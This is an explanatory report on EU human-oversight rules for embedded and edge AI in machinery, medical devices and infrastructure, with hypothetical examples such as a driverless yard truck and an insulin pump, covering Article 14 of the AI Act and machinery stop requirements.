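# Human oversight requirements for embedded and edge AI systems under safety regulation

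## Which devices the rules cover, and from when

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person can watch what an AI system does, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. In the European Union, the duty to provide for this oversight comes mainly from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems, the class that faces the Act's strictest product rules. Makers of machines, vehicles and medical devices find the requirement hard to meet because their products may react faster than any person can, and some work out of network range.

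Engineers use two overlapping terms for the AI in such products. An embedded AI system sits inside a physical product, and its output affects what the product does. Edge AI runs its model on or near the device that uses it, rather than in a distant data centre. For example, a shop's visitor counter that runs on a small computer under the till is edge AI, even though it doesn't control anything. Neither term determines a product's legal status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the Act's product rules as covering AI that a firm supplies as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, as well as AI inside the product.

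A hypothetical driverless truck moves trailers around a logistics yard with patchy wireless coverage. All its figures are assumed. It travels at 2 metres per second, about 7 km/h, and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops in one second and one metre once the brakes act. An onboard camera and model detect people and command the brakes. A remote supervisor monitors the truck over the wireless link and can order a stop. The truck never uses public roads, so it falls under machinery law rather than road vehicle law.

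The law divides responsibility for the truck among several parties. The manufacturer builds the truck and sells it under its own name. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The manufacturer is often also the provider. The company that runs the yard is the deployer, because it uses the AI under its own authority. The person in the control room is the overseer, whom machinery law calls the supervisor.

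### Who checks a product before sale

Before selling a regulated product in the EU, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the product meets its legal requirements. EU product laws build these assessments from standard modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks the product itself and declares it compliant. Most other modules involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. Under module B, for instance, the notified body examines the design, and a second module then covers production.

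Harmonised standards influence which module a manufacturer can use. These are European technical standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that follows one is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. For example, Annex I of the new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, lists the more hazardous kinds of machinery in two parts. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of Part A products must always use a notified body. Manufacturers of Part B products may declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

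### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which deals with products, applies to an AI system that meets two conditions. First, the system must be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Second, the law must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by someone other than the manufacturer.

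That second condition is complicated by laws that let manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. In the European Commission's view, a system is still high-risk if its manufacturer takes that option. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes clear that high-risk status alone does not oblige anyone to hire a notified body.

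Whether this route covers a device depends on the definition of "safety component". Lawmakers rewrote it in the Omnibus because they thought the old definition was too vague and likely to cover too much. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The provider controls the first test by stating a purpose in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. It has much less control over the second, which depends on how the product behaves when the AI goes wrong.

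In the European Commission's example, an AI system tunes a gas boiler's combustion to save energy, which is not a safety function. The system is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. A system that only plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission's broad idea of failure includes missed detections, false alarms, gradual drift, loss of availability and late outputs.

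Three new paragraphs in Article 6 mark out the edges:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- **Article 6(1b)** brings back any such system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- **Article 6(1c)** concerns the third-party condition. A product that needs an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that harms nobody, does not meet it.

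The definition covers danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. On a literal reading, an optimiser whose failure could wreck stock in an unstaffed warehouse, but could never hurt a person, might fall outside the class. The Commission's guidelines do not resolve this, since they date from May 2026 and interpret the older text. They are also still a draft, and the general chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

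The other route, Article 6(2), covers AI intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. One entry that matters a good deal for devices is safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This route has no third-party condition, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* still calls it a narrow gateway because a system must first be a safety component. A provider can also argue, under Article 6(3), that its system poses no significant risk, but it must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

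### Sections A and B, and the move of machinery

The duties for a high-risk product depend on which section of Annex I lists the law that governs it. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and whoever carries out the ordinary conformity assessment also checks them. For products under Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, only Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and the Act's closing provisions apply in full. The Act still classifies the AI systems in these products as high-risk, but their providers have no human oversight duty under it until the sector's own law contains one.

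The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also ordered the Commission to add the missing requirements to machinery law through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts will amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (not Annex III of the AI Act). They must reflect all the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. An equivalent duty for the company that runs the truck yard would have to come from somewhere else, such as workplace safety law.

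No draft of these acts seems to be public yet. In August 2026 two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the Commission had begun work on the change. IBF Solutions, a product-safety software company that follows machinery law closely, still described the delegated acts and a related request for standards as "envisaged" in its overview, last amended on 11 November 2026. Once the Commission adopts an act, Parliament and the Council will have two months to object, or four if either asks for more time.

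For products that stayed in Section A, a new Article 2(13) of the AI Act allows the Commission to limit specific duties where the product's own law already protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so in principle the Commission could remove part of the human oversight requirement for a product whose own law has an equivalent.

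### The dates

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply and replaces the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's acts under Article 2(13) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in Section A products; the AI requirements for machinery must apply by the same day |

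Some older documents give 14 January 2027 as the date for machinery. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that this was a miscalculation, which a corrigendum fixed within days of publication.

The two AI Act dates are later than lawmakers first planned, mainly because the standards are late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286 on providers' quality management systems, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

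Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a Section A product can avoid a notified body through standards-based self-assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, covering all the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it covers quality management, which is a separate obligation.

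The Act will apply to systems already on sale only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. EU lawmakers specified that a system counts as already on sale if the first unit of its type and model reached the market before that date. A company that lawfully sells one unit in July 2028 can therefore go on selling identical units for years with no new certificate. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

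It is unclear how much the exemption helps machinery makers. It covers duties under the AI Act, but their AI duties will arise under the Machinery Regulation, and the delegated acts may or may not contain a similar exemption. There are hints of a stricter approach in the expert group's minutes. Certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire, but products subject to new requirements, including those on AI safety, must meet those too. A supplementary certificate can cover just the new requirements.

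### Four devices classified

The truck's person detector is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* lists a similar vision system, which spots people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The Commission's draft counts both Part A and Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as meeting the third-party condition. Part A includes safety functions that depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A detector that keeps learning in the yard fits that description, but it is arguable whether one whose model was frozen before sale does. Part B covers protective devices that detect people, which includes the detector if a supplier sells it separately. The detector is therefore probably high-risk, with some doubt about a frozen model that the truck maker builds in itself. Either way, the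 truck maker has no oversight duty under the AI Act. Its duties will come from machinery law, which has its own rules on autonomous machines and their connections from January 2027 and must add the AI requirements by August 2028.

An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose is an easier case. Recital 50 of the AI Act lists medical devices among the products concerned, a dosing error can kill, and medical device law requires a notified body for such a pump. The AI is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1). Because medical devices are in Section A, Article 14 will bind the provider directly from 2 August 2028, unless a proposed reform of medical device law changes this first.

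A camera that rejects crooked labels on a bottling line is not high-risk, because Article 6(1a) was written for systems like this. But the classification depends on the installation. If the camera's signal also swings a heavy reject arm through a space where people work, a wrong output could injure someone. Article 6(1b) then applies, and the manufacturer has to check the third-party condition.

Suppose the water-network controller opens and closes valves to keep the pressure in drinking-water mains within safe limits. It would then be covered under Annex III. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system as high-risk, and the case is stronger for a system that controls the pressure. The controller's provider and deployer would both have duties under the AI Act from 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than for the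 pump. A controller that only schedules water pumps to run when electricity is cheap, with independent safety valves as backup, would probably fall outside Annex III.

Coverage is sometimes uncertain because the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Its page on infrastructure treats a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as harmless because separate safety systems keep working without it. Its product guidelines, however, list detecting maintenance needs as a safety function where neglected maintenance could hurt someone. For electricity grids, the page includes AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load and shutdown, but excludes AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check. Utilities with a tool between those two descriptions will struggle to tell whether it is included.

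### The dispute over machinery

Lawmakers said they moved machinery because of overlap between laws. A machine's vision system for detecting people, for example, would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the benefit as a single conformity assessment, where a manufacturer might otherwise have faced separate ones for the AI component and the whole machine. On this account, the obligations move to another law rather than disappearing. EUROGIP adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

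In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that machinery workers must now wait until August 2028 for an equivalent to the AI Act's rules on data, logs and oversight, and that nobody knows what it will contain. They give the hypothetical example of a forklift, a type of system those rules were written for, whose AI should brake for pedestrians but misses a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani attribute the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

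The unions have the stronger argument about overlap. The Act already let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management, and made the AI requirements part of the product's ordinary assessment. The European Commission wrote in May 2026 that these mechanisms allow a single compliance framework and avoid duplication. That is difficult to reconcile with the claim that machinery had to be taken out.

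Their complaint about timing is weaker. The same Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for every Annex I product to 2 August 2028, so if the delegated acts arrive on time, the rules will apply to forklifts no later than to insulin pumps. Machinery law will also cover some AI hazards before then. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to include in their risk assessment any hazards that arise as a machine's behaviour evolves, although it has no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data.

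The acts could still come late or require less than the AI Act does. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those made for the AI Act. But as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, and the Machinery Regulation currently lacks most of the relevant requirements. If the Commission misses its deadline, the pump maker's duties under the AI Act will still start on 2 August 2028, but the truck maker's duties will not.

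## What effective human oversight requires

The Omnibus did not change what Article 14 requires. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, still has the five paragraphs that lawmakers adopted in 2024. The truck examples below assume that the delegated acts for machinery follow Article 14 closely.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Under paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and the design must include suitable human-machine interface tools. A provider therefore can't comply just by telling customers to monitor the device. If the device has no screen, the interface must be elsewhere. For the truck, that could mean a console in the control room, plus a status light and a stop control on the vehicle. The Act does not define "effectively". It requires oversight during the period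 of use, not of each output, which is an important distinction for fast devices.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that persist after the provider has met the other design requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Suppose the truck's detector performs badly in heavy rain. The maker should first try to improve the detector. If some risk remains, one way to reduce it is to have a supervisor who can slow the trucks when it rains. A measure that makes accidents more likely does not serve the article's purpose, even if it adds human involvement.

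Paragraph 3 divides oversight measures according to who carries them out. The provider builds some into the system before sale, such as a remote stop command, and identifies others for the deployer to put in place, such as a minimum number of supervisors per shift at the yard. The provider may rely on one kind or both, but it must work out the measures before sale.

Paragraph 4 requires providers to supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities.

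Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do and monitoring its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Monitoring is harder with edge AI because the outputs stay on the device unless someone designs a way to retrieve them. If the truck transmits only its position, the supervisor cannot tell that the camera lens is dirty.

Under point (b), overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give recommendations. The clause therefore bears more directly on a dosing aid that a nurse consults than on a brake that acts alone, though a supervisor who has watched the brake work a thousand times may also stop looking. The clause requires only awareness, so a provider need not show that overseers are free of the bias. In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced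 error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live operation could become a real one. A yard operator could run a similar exercise in a simulator where the truck fails to detect a pedestrian.

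Point (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly. When a brake stops a truck, people see only that the truck has stopped, so the supervisor needs to know the reason, which might be a person, a shadow or a failed sensor. AESIA recommends that systems word this kind of information differently for different people. For the pump, physicians would get medical detail, technicians would get the same facts in engineering terms, and patients would get the kind of explanation a doctor gives at a check-up.

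Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The clause offers these actions as alternatives, so it does not require every output to be reversible. Some physical devices produce outputs that cannot be reversed. For example, nobody can reverse a dose of insulin once it is in the body, although someone can suspend the next one.

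Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, although for some devices a standstill is not a safe state.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that picks out faces in a crowd. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law may waive this requirement for policing and border control. Although the rule doesn't cover trucks or pumps, it shows how lawmakers write a requirement when they want people to confirm each result.

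*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the design rules in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 separate requirements, which four raters sorted by type. Twelve come from Article 14. The raters classed eight of these as addressing risks specific to AI, such as automation bias or a missing stop function, four as process duties, and none as mainly a duty to produce documents. The exact split is debatable, because all four raters work in AI at one institution, none is described as a lawyer, and they agreed least often about which requirements address AI risks. But the result fits the wording of Article 14, which a provider cannot satisfy with a manual alone.

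### How the qualifying phrases limit the duty

Several phrases soften these duties, and it matters which words each one qualifies.

Oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which can raise or lower the duty. The same truck might need little attention at night in a fenced yard with nobody on foot, but a dedicated supervisor at shift change. AESIA adds that, other things being equal, the less a person can oversee a system, the more verification and governance it needs. For a device that acts too fast for anyone to check, this would shift much of the burden to testing before sale.

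"When technically feasible" qualifies only the measures that the provider builds in. If the yard's wireless coverage cannot carry live video, the truck maker need not build a live video feed. It must still find another measure, such as instructing the operator to keep people out of the dead spots, because paragraph 3 requires at least one kind of measure and paragraph 1 has no exception for feasibility. Read literally, the two paragraphs prohibit a provider from selling a high-risk system that nobody could oversee effectively.

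Paragraph 4 requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a patient and a hospital technician do not need the same understanding of a pump. It is less clear whether a provider can leave out an ability altogether. The phrase seems to allow this where the ability would serve no purpose, such as a live explanation of each braking decision that nobody could read in time. Providing no way to stop the truck would be much harder to justify.

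### What the deployer receives and must do

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose and accuracy, known circumstances in which it may create risks, the oversight measures under Article 14, and the computing hardware and maintenance it needs. Schnitzer and colleagues counted 16 requirements in this article and classified 14 of them as documentation duties.

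The hardware item deserves more attention for edge AI than for software in a data centre. A truck could brake late if its model runs on a slower onboard computer than the one the provider tested. The provider also uses the instructions to pass on the measures it expects the deployer to carry out. Good instructions for the yard would state how many trucks one supervisor can watch, how much coverage the link needs, and what to do where there is no coverage.

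Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Authority is the easiest of these requirements to neglect. A supervisor who needs the shift manager's permission to stop a truck lacks authority, and arguably so does one who loses part of a bonus every time a truck stops.

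Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires someone who can override the system, not just someone who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, thinks regulators will struggle to verify this ability. They can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but this is a poor guide to whether that person could intervene when needed. This seems right about paperwork but is less convincing about drills, since an inspector who watches a supervisor respond to a few forced errors would learn something about the supervisor's ability.

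Article 26 will not apply to every device. The delegated acts for machinery need not include it, and a patient who wears an insulin pump at home is not a deployer because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

### Approval, supervision and presence

Engineers and lawyers use "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what the person's action causes. An approver must act before the system produces any effective output. A supervisor can change or stop a system that runs by default. The practical test is whether the system, such as an automated truck, waits or keeps going when the person does nothing.

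Approving a system's actions and watching it with the power to veto can look very similar. On a well-known scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. One person can also do both jobs. For example, a yard might require a supervisor to approve each truck's departure from a loading dock, then have the same supervisor watch as the truck drives itself.

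Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks. Having a person approve each request or supervise from a console does not guarantee this kind of oversight. The approver may click "approve" every time without thinking, and the supervisor may be watching a console that has lost its link to a truck. Baum and Laux acknowledge that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

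Baum and Laux go further and argue that someone acting as an approver is never an overseer, because the approver is part of the process that needs overseeing. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, whose article on human oversight includes an approval requirement, the rule on confirming biometric matches, though they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. Their narrower point, that a compulsory click is not evidence that anyone is exercising judgment, is more convincing.

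### What regulators have said so far

The European Commission has mostly written about whether human involvement takes a system out of the high-risk class. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation on the draft guidelines. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final text appears to be out as of early December.

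For the sensitive uses in Annex III, the European Commission takes the view that only a system's intended purpose determines its class, so adding a person does not change it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm briefing, describes this as the lack of a human-in-the-loop exemption. The water-network controller therefore stays high-risk even if an engineer has to confirm every valve movement.

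Human involvement can still help a provider show that a task is narrow, is preparatory or only improves finished human work, which are grounds for exemption under Article 6(3). But the Commission considers a system that recommends a specific action to be doing more than a preparatory task. The exemption also does not apply to products that are high-risk under Article 6(1), such as the insulin pump.

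The draft comes closest to setting a standard for human review in its comments on another exemption, which covers AI that looks for departures from past decisions. The European Commission expects that review to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and to consider both the AI's result and the factors behind the original decision. This standard suits an official rechecking a file but is of little use for overseeing a moving truck. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, but it has not yet explained how much oversight Article 14 demands.

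AESIA's guide is more specific. It grew out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out the rules with the authorities, and it is not binding. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the Omnibus, and AESIA intends to update it. It says that a human must always have ultimate responsibility for critical decisions. Below that, it describes two levels of autonomy:

- **Human in the loop**, where a person validates each action before it takes effect. AESIA usually recommends this for high-risk uses, even when there are many actions.
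- **Human on the loop**, where the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk uses, because some effects on people's rights are hard to undo.

Whichever level of oversight applies, AESIA wants a way to deactivate the system immediately and a record of what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. The deployer chooses the level, and the provider has to build the mechanisms for it.

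This scheme covers approval beforehand and correction afterwards, but leaves out a supervisor who watches a machine live and can stop it. AESIA's doubts about "on the loop" therefore don't really concern the truck's supervisor. The guide is also in some tension with itself, because its introduction concedes that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

Its pump example avoids the difficulty by describing a slow device. The system proposes the next dose, a doctor approves or adjusts it, and the patient then fills the pump and administers the insulin. But automated pumps commonly adjust delivery every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for a doctor to approve each adjustment.

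### The argument that a fast brake cannot comply

If AESIA's usual recommendation were the legal standard, an AI emergency brake would be in trouble. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The AI that detects people and commands the brake is a high-risk system, so its design must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Effective oversight means that a person can review each output and override it before it takes effect.
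3. The brake acts within milliseconds, which is far too fast for a person to review anything.
4. Nobody can therefore oversee the brake effectively.
5. A provider may not sell a high-risk system that does not meet the oversight requirement, so it may not sell the brake.

Most of this argument is sound. The truck's own detector may not be high-risk, as explained above, but many similar systems clearly are. Nobody disputes that people are slower than the brake, and the Act prohibits the sale of high-risk systems that fail its design requirements. The conclusion therefore depends on whether oversight means reviewing each output.

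Point (d) of paragraph 4 arguably covers emergency stops, since it requires overseers to be able to override the output "in any particular situation". The oversight duty also increases with risk, and a brake that protects pedestrians carries about as much risk as any part of the truck.

However, the rest of the article supports the opposite reading. Paragraph 1 requires oversight during the period of use. Paragraph 5 requires confirmation of each result only for biometric identification, as an addition to the ordinary measures. If every high-risk output already needed a person's review, much of that addition would be redundant. Point (d) itself includes deciding not to use the system, which a person can do well before any emergency.

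Reviewing each braking decision is even harder to reconcile with the purpose in paragraph 2, which is to minimise danger. Once the brakes act, the truck stops within one metre. If the supervisor first had to look at the camera picture and confirm, and this took 1.5 seconds (another assumed figure), the truck would roll a further three metres at full speed, quadrupling the stopping distance to four metres. AESIA prefers approval because some harm is difficult to undo, but with an emergency brake, waiting for approval causes such harm.

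The strict reading would also ban protective devices that the Act sets out to regulate, because they could never comply. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission lists AI that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions as an example of a safety function, which helps to bring it into the high-risk class. The Commission also points out, in its chapter on Annex III, that classing a system as high-risk does not prohibit its use.

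### Overseeing the brake without reviewing each stop

A better account is that people oversee the brake at other moments: when they switch it on, set its limits, monitor its performance and withdraw it from use. Article 14 supports each to some extent, although none is enough alone.

Switching the system on is the weakest form of oversight. Point (d) covers the decision whether to use the system, and an operator might reasonably keep the trucks parked on a foggy morning. But someone who starts a truck and walks away is not overseeing it while it is in use.

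Setting limits contributes more to effective oversight. Baum and Laux accept that a driver cannot correct a car's emergency braking in real time, but argue that people can still exercise control in advance, for instance by adjusting the sensitivity or the distance at which the brake triggers, perhaps within a range fixed by law. They count this as human involvement only if the setting relates to a particular place of use and people can revise it after seeing how the system behaves, so a threshold fixed permanently at the factory is just ordinary design.

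For the truck, the most useful limit may be on speed. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a supervisor who halves the limit to 1 m/s in a busy aisle cuts it from one metre to 25 centimetres. This reduces risk without anyone having to review a braking decision. Adjustable settings can also increase risk, because an operator who is tired of false stops may turn the sensitivity down. The provider therefore needs to restrict how far it can be lowered.

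Monitoring corresponds to point (a). A supervisor or safety manager could review each week how often the trucks braked and why, and ask for changes if the pattern looked wrong. Baum and Laux regard such periodic review as another form of supervision, one that corrects future behaviour but not the decision already made. In this case, the review would not reveal people the detector missed, because the detector does not record its misses and its log will look normal. The operator needs an independent source of information, such as a second sensor or reports of near misses from people in the yard.

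The supervisor must be able to take a truck out of service, and the deployer must suspend use when a risk appears. These measures only work if monitoring reveals the problem and the person who notices it has the authority to act.

The brake can fail in two ways. If it stops the truck for a shadow, this usually causes a delay, and the supervisor can check the scene and release the truck afterwards. An override that could cancel the brake halfway through a stop would be dangerous. If the brake fails to react to a person, there is no output to override, so the supervisor needs a separate way to stop the truck, which falls under point (e). Whether the supervisor could notice and react in time is an empirical question rather than a legal one. The supervisor therefore mainly oversees the truck's movement, and oversees the brake only indirectly.

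Providers could stretch this account too far by claiming that an off switch and some settings, which almost any system has, amount to oversight. The account is justified for the brake because the brake acts too fast for a person to review each stop in practice, and requiring a review would make people less safe. That justification may not apply to the water-network controller. If a valve takes several minutes to close, an engineer has time to check the command and cancel it, so a provider who offered only a monthly review would struggle to show that this was commensurate with the risk to a city's water supply.

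### What remains unsettled

The text supports supervision rather than approval as the general standard, and an AI brake that acts in milliseconds can comply with it. It does not settle whether advance limits, periodic monitoring and withdrawal are enough when nobody is watching live. Points (d) and (e) suggest that someone must be able to intervene during operation, but "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room to argue that a particular device does not need this. Baum and Laux also allow that setting limits can count as oversight, but only if the person who sets them meets their definition of an overseer, which includes consciously monitoring the system and being able to step in, so a speed limit that nobody revisits would not qualify.

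The meaning of "effectively" is also unsettled. The Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements and the draft European standard on oversight may help clarify it. For the truck, the answer also depends on the delegated acts. In the meantime, a Spanish inspector could reasonably start from AESIA's preference for approving each action. A provider of a fast device would be wise to record why approval would increase the danger and which other measures it uses instead.

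South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in listed fields that include medical devices, drinking water and transport, so the insulin pump and the water controller are plausible candidates. Article 34 requires businesses to ensure that people manage and supervise such AI, alongside duties on risk management, user protection, explanation and documentation. The Act has no counterpart to the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act. It allows the science minister to publish more detailed measures and recommend that businesses follow them, and a business can also count as compliant if it has taken equivalent steps under another law. A Korean provider of a fast brake would therefore face no clause about overriding the output "in any particular situation", but would have less guidance on how much oversight is enough.

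## Stopping, overriding and reaching a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a system in a safe state, but it does not specify the kind of stop or how reliable it must be. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) is more precise and distinguishes three kinds of stop in Annex III, sections 1.2.4.1 to 1.2.4.3.

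### Stops, overrides and takeovers

A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill. The machine must then cut the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it) so that a control fault can't restart it. The stop control must have priority over the start controls so that one operator's start command can't cancel another's stop. The European Commission gives these reasons in its guide to the old Machinery Directive, whose wording on stops is almost identical.

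An operational stop leaves the actuators powered, usually so that work can resume quickly. A control fault could then set the machine moving again, so the control system has to monitor and maintain the standstill.

An emergency stop is meant to avert existing or imminent danger. People must be able to see and reach the control quickly, and it must work in every operating mode. It must stop the hazardous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. Once someone presses it, the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the control. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one.

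Portable machines that people hold or guide by hand don't need an emergency stop. Other machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger. The European Commission gives the example of a machine that would become unstable or break up if it stopped much faster than normal. The normal stop control on such a machine must be easy to find and reach, even for people who don't know the machine.

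Emergency stops supplement other safeguards but do not replace them. An emergency stop works only after someone notices the danger and presses the button, so the truck maker cannot leave out the person detector just because each truck has a stop button on both sides.

When an overseer overrides an AI system, the system keeps running but the person replaces or cancels one of its outputs. For instance, an engineer might hold a valve open after the water-network controller sends a command to close it. In a manual takeover, a person performs the control task until handing it back. This demands more than pressing a stop button, because the person has to know what the machine is doing and be able to control it.

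Machinery law gives the truck's supervisor only some of these powers. Under section 3.2.4, the remote supervisory function may let the supervisor only stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. Someone who steers it remotely with a joystick is legally a driver, so a truck with a joystick mode must also meet the rules for remote-controlled machinery. The list also omits lowering the speed limit, so read literally, it would prevent a supervisor from slowing the trucks from the console when it rains, and the yard would have to change the limit through a separate setting. The delegated acts for machinery would be a good place to fix this.

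Section 3.2.4 also contains a condition that seems badly drafted. The supervisor may use these powers only while able to see the truck's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices are working. As written, this also applies to stopping, so a supervisor whose video had failed could not order a stop. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede automatic or manual stopping. The condition makes much more sense for starting and moving the truck. The Commission is preparing a guide to the new Regulation, but the explanations on autonomous mobile machines are still unfinished, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last amended on 11 November 2026.

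Section 3.3.3 excludes the "travelling function" from the three stop provisions, so they apply to equipment such as an arm that lifts the front of a trailer, but not to the truck's wheels. When driving, the truck must slow down, stop and stay put safely under every load, speed, ground and gradient condition that the maker allows for. If wet ground halved its deceleration to 1 m/s² (an assumed figure), the braking distance would double to two metres, and the maker would have to design for that or prohibit driving in the wet. The distinctions between the stops are still useful when designing the brakes.

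### Stop categories and performance levels

IEC 60204-1, an international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page for users of its robot arms, summarizes the definitions. The last column of the table follows from the Regulation's rules on energy supply and from DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook by Germany's statutory accident insurers. The handbook pairs emergency stops only with functions of category 0 or 1.

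| Stop category | Power to the actuators | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Normal or emergency stop |
| 1 | Stays on while the machine brakes, then cut | Normal or emergency stop |
| 2 | Stays on during and after the stop | Operational stop |

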